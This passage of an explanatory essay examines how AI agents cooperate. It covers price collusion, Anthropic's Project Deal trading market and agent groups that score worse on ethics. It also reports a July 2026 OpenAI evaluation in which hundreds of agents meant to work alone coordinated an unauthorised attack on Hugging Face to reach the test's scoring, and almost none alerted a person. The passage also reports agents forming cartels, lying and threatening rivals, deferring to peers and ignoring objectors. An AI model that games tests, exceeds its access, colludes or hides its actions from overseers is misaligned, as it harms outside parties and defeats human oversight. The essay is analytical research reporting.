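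Matching prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, since sellers of identical goods also end up charging the same when they compete fiercely. Anthropic counts the matching as collusion but doesn't report how high the prices were. If they were high, the agents were better at colluding than people usually are. Huck, Normann and Oechssler found in *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (2004) that volunteers who could not talk to each other sometimes colluded in pairs but never in groups of four or five. Those volunteers chose quantities instead of prices, so the comparison is rough.

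Training seems to matter too. Anderson describes a business simulation in which Claude models lied, threatened rivals, refused refunds and formed illegal cartels. Anthropic attributed this to two kinds of training, one for business tasks and one for withstanding hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out of the training of Claude Opus 4.8. So a developer can make its agents less inclined to form cartels, but training them not to be exploited may make them more inclined to do so.

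### Cartels and competition law

Human cartels last longer than the one-round prisoner's dilemma suggests, though not as long as their members hope. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), a research review by Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow, puts the average life of a cartel at about five years. Many collapsed within a year, while others lasted for decades. Arguments over terms ended more of them than secret cheating did, which fits Fearon's point about long agreements. These figures cover only cartels that were discovered.

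Nobody knows how long pricing agents would continue to collude in a real market. They can detect a price cut at once and don't need to meet in person, but a developer may replace them within months. Offering reduced fines to the first firm that confesses would work less well, because an owner who doesn't know what its agent is doing can't confess to it. However, agents that negotiate in writing leave better evidence than people who talk on the phone.

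European law bans price agreements and also looser contacts through which firms knowingly coordinate. But neither American nor European law stops a firm from watching a rival's public prices and responding on its own. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines treat a pricing algorithm like an employee, so a firm can't escape liability by saying software chose the price. On that basis, the minimum prices agreed over Anthropic's private channel would be illegal in a real European market. Matching prices through the public list would probably be legal if each agent decided independently, even if customers paid just as much.

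Recent American measures deal mostly with rivals that use the same software. In November 2025 RealPage, whose software recommends rents, agreed to settle a federal case by no longer basing its recommendations on rival landlords' current private data. A California law in force since January 2026 prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or forcing others to adopt the prices it recommends. New York has barred landlords from using software that coordinates rents. But using the same software is not always illegal. In 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had separately bought the same pricing software.

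None of this clearly covers two different agents that learn, without contact, to keep prices high. Germany's competition authority might be able to act in such a case. Since 2023 it has been able to order changes in a market where competition is seriously disrupted, without first proving that any firm broke the law.

### A fair deal with the weaker agent

A cartel's customers lose out from a deal they have no part in. People can also lose out from a deal made on their behalf, if the agent bargaining for them is weaker than the other side's.

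For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 company employees let Claude agents trade their belongings in December 2025. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each agent had $100 to spend, and nobody could intervene once trading began. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then met to hand over the goods. One person had bought a snowboard identical to one they already owned.

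That was one of four markets run in parallel, and the only one whose deals counted. In two markets, including the real one, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, less capable model. Participants didn't know about the difference.

Opus agents made about two more deals per person than Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

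Either price may have left both people better off. Suppose the seller would have accepted $30 and the buyer would have paid up to $70, so the trade created $40 of value. The seller gets $35 of that value at $65, but only $8 at $38. Even at $38, the seller does better than by keeping the bike, so they have no obvious reason to complain.

Participants seemed to see little difference between deals made by Opus agents and those made by Haiku agents. They rated each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 in the middle. Opus deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Averages near 4 could hide deals that were unfair in opposite directions, but participants' other answers also suggest they saw little difference. They were only slightly more satisfied with individual deals made by Opus, and chance could explain the gap. Among 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market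 and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

People also couldn't make up for a weaker agent by telling it to bargain hard. Those instructions had no significant effect on prices after Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. The participants were colleagues trading second-hand goods, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. The stakes would be higher with a landlord or an insurer, whose agent might be much stronger. And customers can't leave over a disadvantage they don't notice. This is a milder form of the problem of unequal strength, since the weaker side can still refuse a deal.

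### The agents that were meant to work alone

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 harmed a company that had made no deal with the agents. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software and had launched tens of thousands of agents. Each was supposed to work alone, under the strictest of the three degrees of separation. The test required an agent to attack a particular program through a particular flaw, and the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way.

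The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a message where other agents could find it, asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than 1,100 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack.

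The agents organised themselves much as researchers who study cooperation would recommend. They took names, divided up the work and agreed that one agent could veto a plan or ask the rest to hold off. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages so that others could check the sender. One agent with a large budget gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. The rules did not always work. One agent gave others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step, then went ahead when nobody answered.

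METR used AI agents to classify why 100 agents joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning how the test was scored, or getting access to the scoring | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining access or resources that the group could share | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
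| Doing work that another agent had assigned | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents or returning a favour | 21 |

The agents could already produce the correct answers by cheating, but they kept going because they believed the scoring would also check how they had got them. It did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) points out. Hugging Face lost control of some of its servers and some private data.

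Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part, and a few limited what they did. But of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. One of them reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that actually alerted one. Some raised their concerns with the group instead, as if it had the authority to decide.

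The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the classification of motives. METR's team had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long records to read, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents involved. METR did not check the classification in detail and warns that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

### Why some agents gave up their own tasks

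METR did not notice any agents free-riding. Most agents shared what they found even when it no longer helped them, and some risked their own tasks to get information for the others.

Agents acting as recruiters looked for volunteers that were about to run out of time. The experiments could destroy a volunteer's chance of finishing its task or end its run. One volunteer announced its experiment and never reported back. The others warned everyone not to repeat it. Another promised to take part, then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter told it that it had nothing to lose and that the result could save hundreds of others, and the volunteer apparently went ahead.

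Many of these sacrifices were smaller than they look. The volunteers often believed they had already seen a forbidden answer and would fail anyway, and one concluded its prospects were "maybe already near zero". In Nowak's terms, the cost c was tiny and the benefit b went to hundreds of agents. Agents could be more careful when they had more to lose. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment cancelled its own version minutes before finishing, because it put the risk of failure at more than 10% and saw little benefit.

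The small sacrifice involved doesn't explain why agents gave any weight to the benefit to others. In i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University, offers three hypotheses. Developers train models to be agreeable, so they may give in to repeated requests. Models also learn from human writing, which is full of solidarity and self-sacrifice. Finally, some training rewards a whole group of agents for a shared result, even if one member does badly.

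The incident gives some support to the first and third. The volunteer that tried to delay gave in under pressure, as an agreeable model might. But other agents helped without pressure, which training for a shared result would better explain. As in Perrault and Wilder's experiment, the same act can come from several motives.

OpenAI's explanation is closest to the third. It trains some agents to delegate work to others and communicate with them, and it believes agents carried this habit over to settings where it had forbidden them to communicate. It also lists agents adopting one another's goals among the causes. According to Anderson, OpenAI thinks training agents to work under a coordinating agent helped teach them to defer to other agents. In one case, an agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because this was unauthorised, and another agent replied "GO" and set a six-minute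 deadline.

This explanation is plausible but untested. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. Anderson also points out that agents were unlikely to find the group unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The group therefore attracted agents that were easier to persuade, so the 90% figure may overstate its influence on a typical agent.

### Groups that behave worse than their members

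A fairer test compares the same model alone and in a group on the same task. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, using 12 tasks in which profit conflicted with the interests of others. Ten were requests for business advice, based on cases in which American regulators had accused companies of breaking the law. One was about how a regional bank could increase its profits, which the lender Countrywide had done through discriminatory lending. The other two were requests for software. One program had to recommend news articles, and false stories drew more views. The other had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, and treatment cost eight times as much as discharge.

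Groups of agents running Claude Opus 4.1 achieved more for the business than single agents did, but scored worse on ethics. Shen and colleagues measured ethics mainly by the published principles that Anthropic trains Claude to follow. For business advice, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point ethics scale. Single agents refused more often, but the gap was still 2.27 points among proposals that attempted the task. Human raters, who did not know which proposals came from groups, also judged the groups' work less ethical.

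Dividing the work caused part of the problem. An agent that saw the whole project thought about who might get hurt, but one assigned a financial forecast usually didn't. When agents in the consultancies raised ethical concerns, others ignored their emails and later stopped writing to them. In one software team, an agent designed a balanced way to rank news but then approved a colleague's plan that promoted as much misinformation as possible.

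Newer models did better, but not in every case. The table shows the gap in ethics between a single agent and a group, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business advice | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The two OpenAI models in the study mostly showed no such gap. With GPT-4.1, single agents scored about as badly as groups. So groups don't always behave worse than their members, but a developer can't assume that a model which behaves well alone will also behave well in a team.

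More capable models may also be less likely to conform to their peers. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), a study of moral questions, found that the less capable models conformed about 92% of the time when three peers all disagreed with them, compared with about 42% for the more capable ones. Even 42% is high, and in July the pressure came from hundreds of peers rather than three.

Agents also treat outsiders differently depending on what they have seen others do. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, gave agents arbitrary group labels and had them share points for ten rounds. The label alone made little difference once a choice meant giving something up. Agents favoured their own group if they had seen its members do so, and almost stopped if they had seen everyone treated equally. If they had seen their group favour the other side, they did that too. These agents can therefore learn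 from one another the hostility to outsiders that Choi and Bowles simulated in early humans, but it is not built into them. An early example of fair treatment could spread in the same way.

### Whose interests count

The abilities that made the July attack possible are also useful, and cooperation can benefit outsiders. When Anthropic's agents searched together for security flaws, the software's users stood to gain, though most of them will never hear of the search. OpenAI says that communication between agents is not a problem in itself.

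Customers could use the same abilities against a cartel. In the lamp example, a shop that undercuts its rival gains $80 in that round, then loses $20 in every later round in which both charge $6 instead of $8. Undercutting is therefore unattractive if the shops expect more than four further rounds. If the customers' agents combine their orders and give the cheaper shop a ten-round contract, undercutting gains $800 before the rival can respond and costs $200 per later contract. The shops would then keep the price up only if they expected more than four further contracts, or 40 rounds.

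The customers' cooperation would harm the shops, and buyers can abuse such power. If employers combined their offers to workers, for example, they would push down wages. Whether cooperation is welcome depends on who is on the other side and how they can respond, so giving everyone an agent would help only if the agents were of similar quality.

Some people will have no agent in the negotiation however good agents become. The borrowers and patients in Shen and colleagues' tasks were not parties to the agents' cooperation, and neither was Hugging Face. A group could assign one agent to represent such people. But Shen and colleagues found that adding reviewers alone did not close the ethics gap, and a group that can stop emailing an objector can carry on without it, so an objector needs the power to stop the work. Even the agents in the July attack sometimes respected such a power. One asked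 the others for consent to email the owner of a private dataset through an account it had no right to use. Another vetoed the email as manipulation of a real person, and the first did not send it.
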